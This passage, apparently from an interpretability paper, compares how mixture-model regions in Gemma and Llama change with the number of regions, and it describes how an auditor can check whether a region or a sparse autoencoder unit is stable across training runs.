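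The number of regions also changes what counts as a concept. In Gemma, larger mixtures had a greater share of narrow regions tied to particular words, but most of Llama's regions stayed broad even with 32,000 of them. An auditor who finds a suspicious region can train another mixture with a different starting point and number of regions, then check whether the same inputs are still grouped together. For a sparse autoencoder, the auditor can do an equivalent check by comparing the inputs that activate a unit in one run with those that activate its closest match in another. Comparing labels would be less reliable, because the same label can cover different sets of inputs in two runs.
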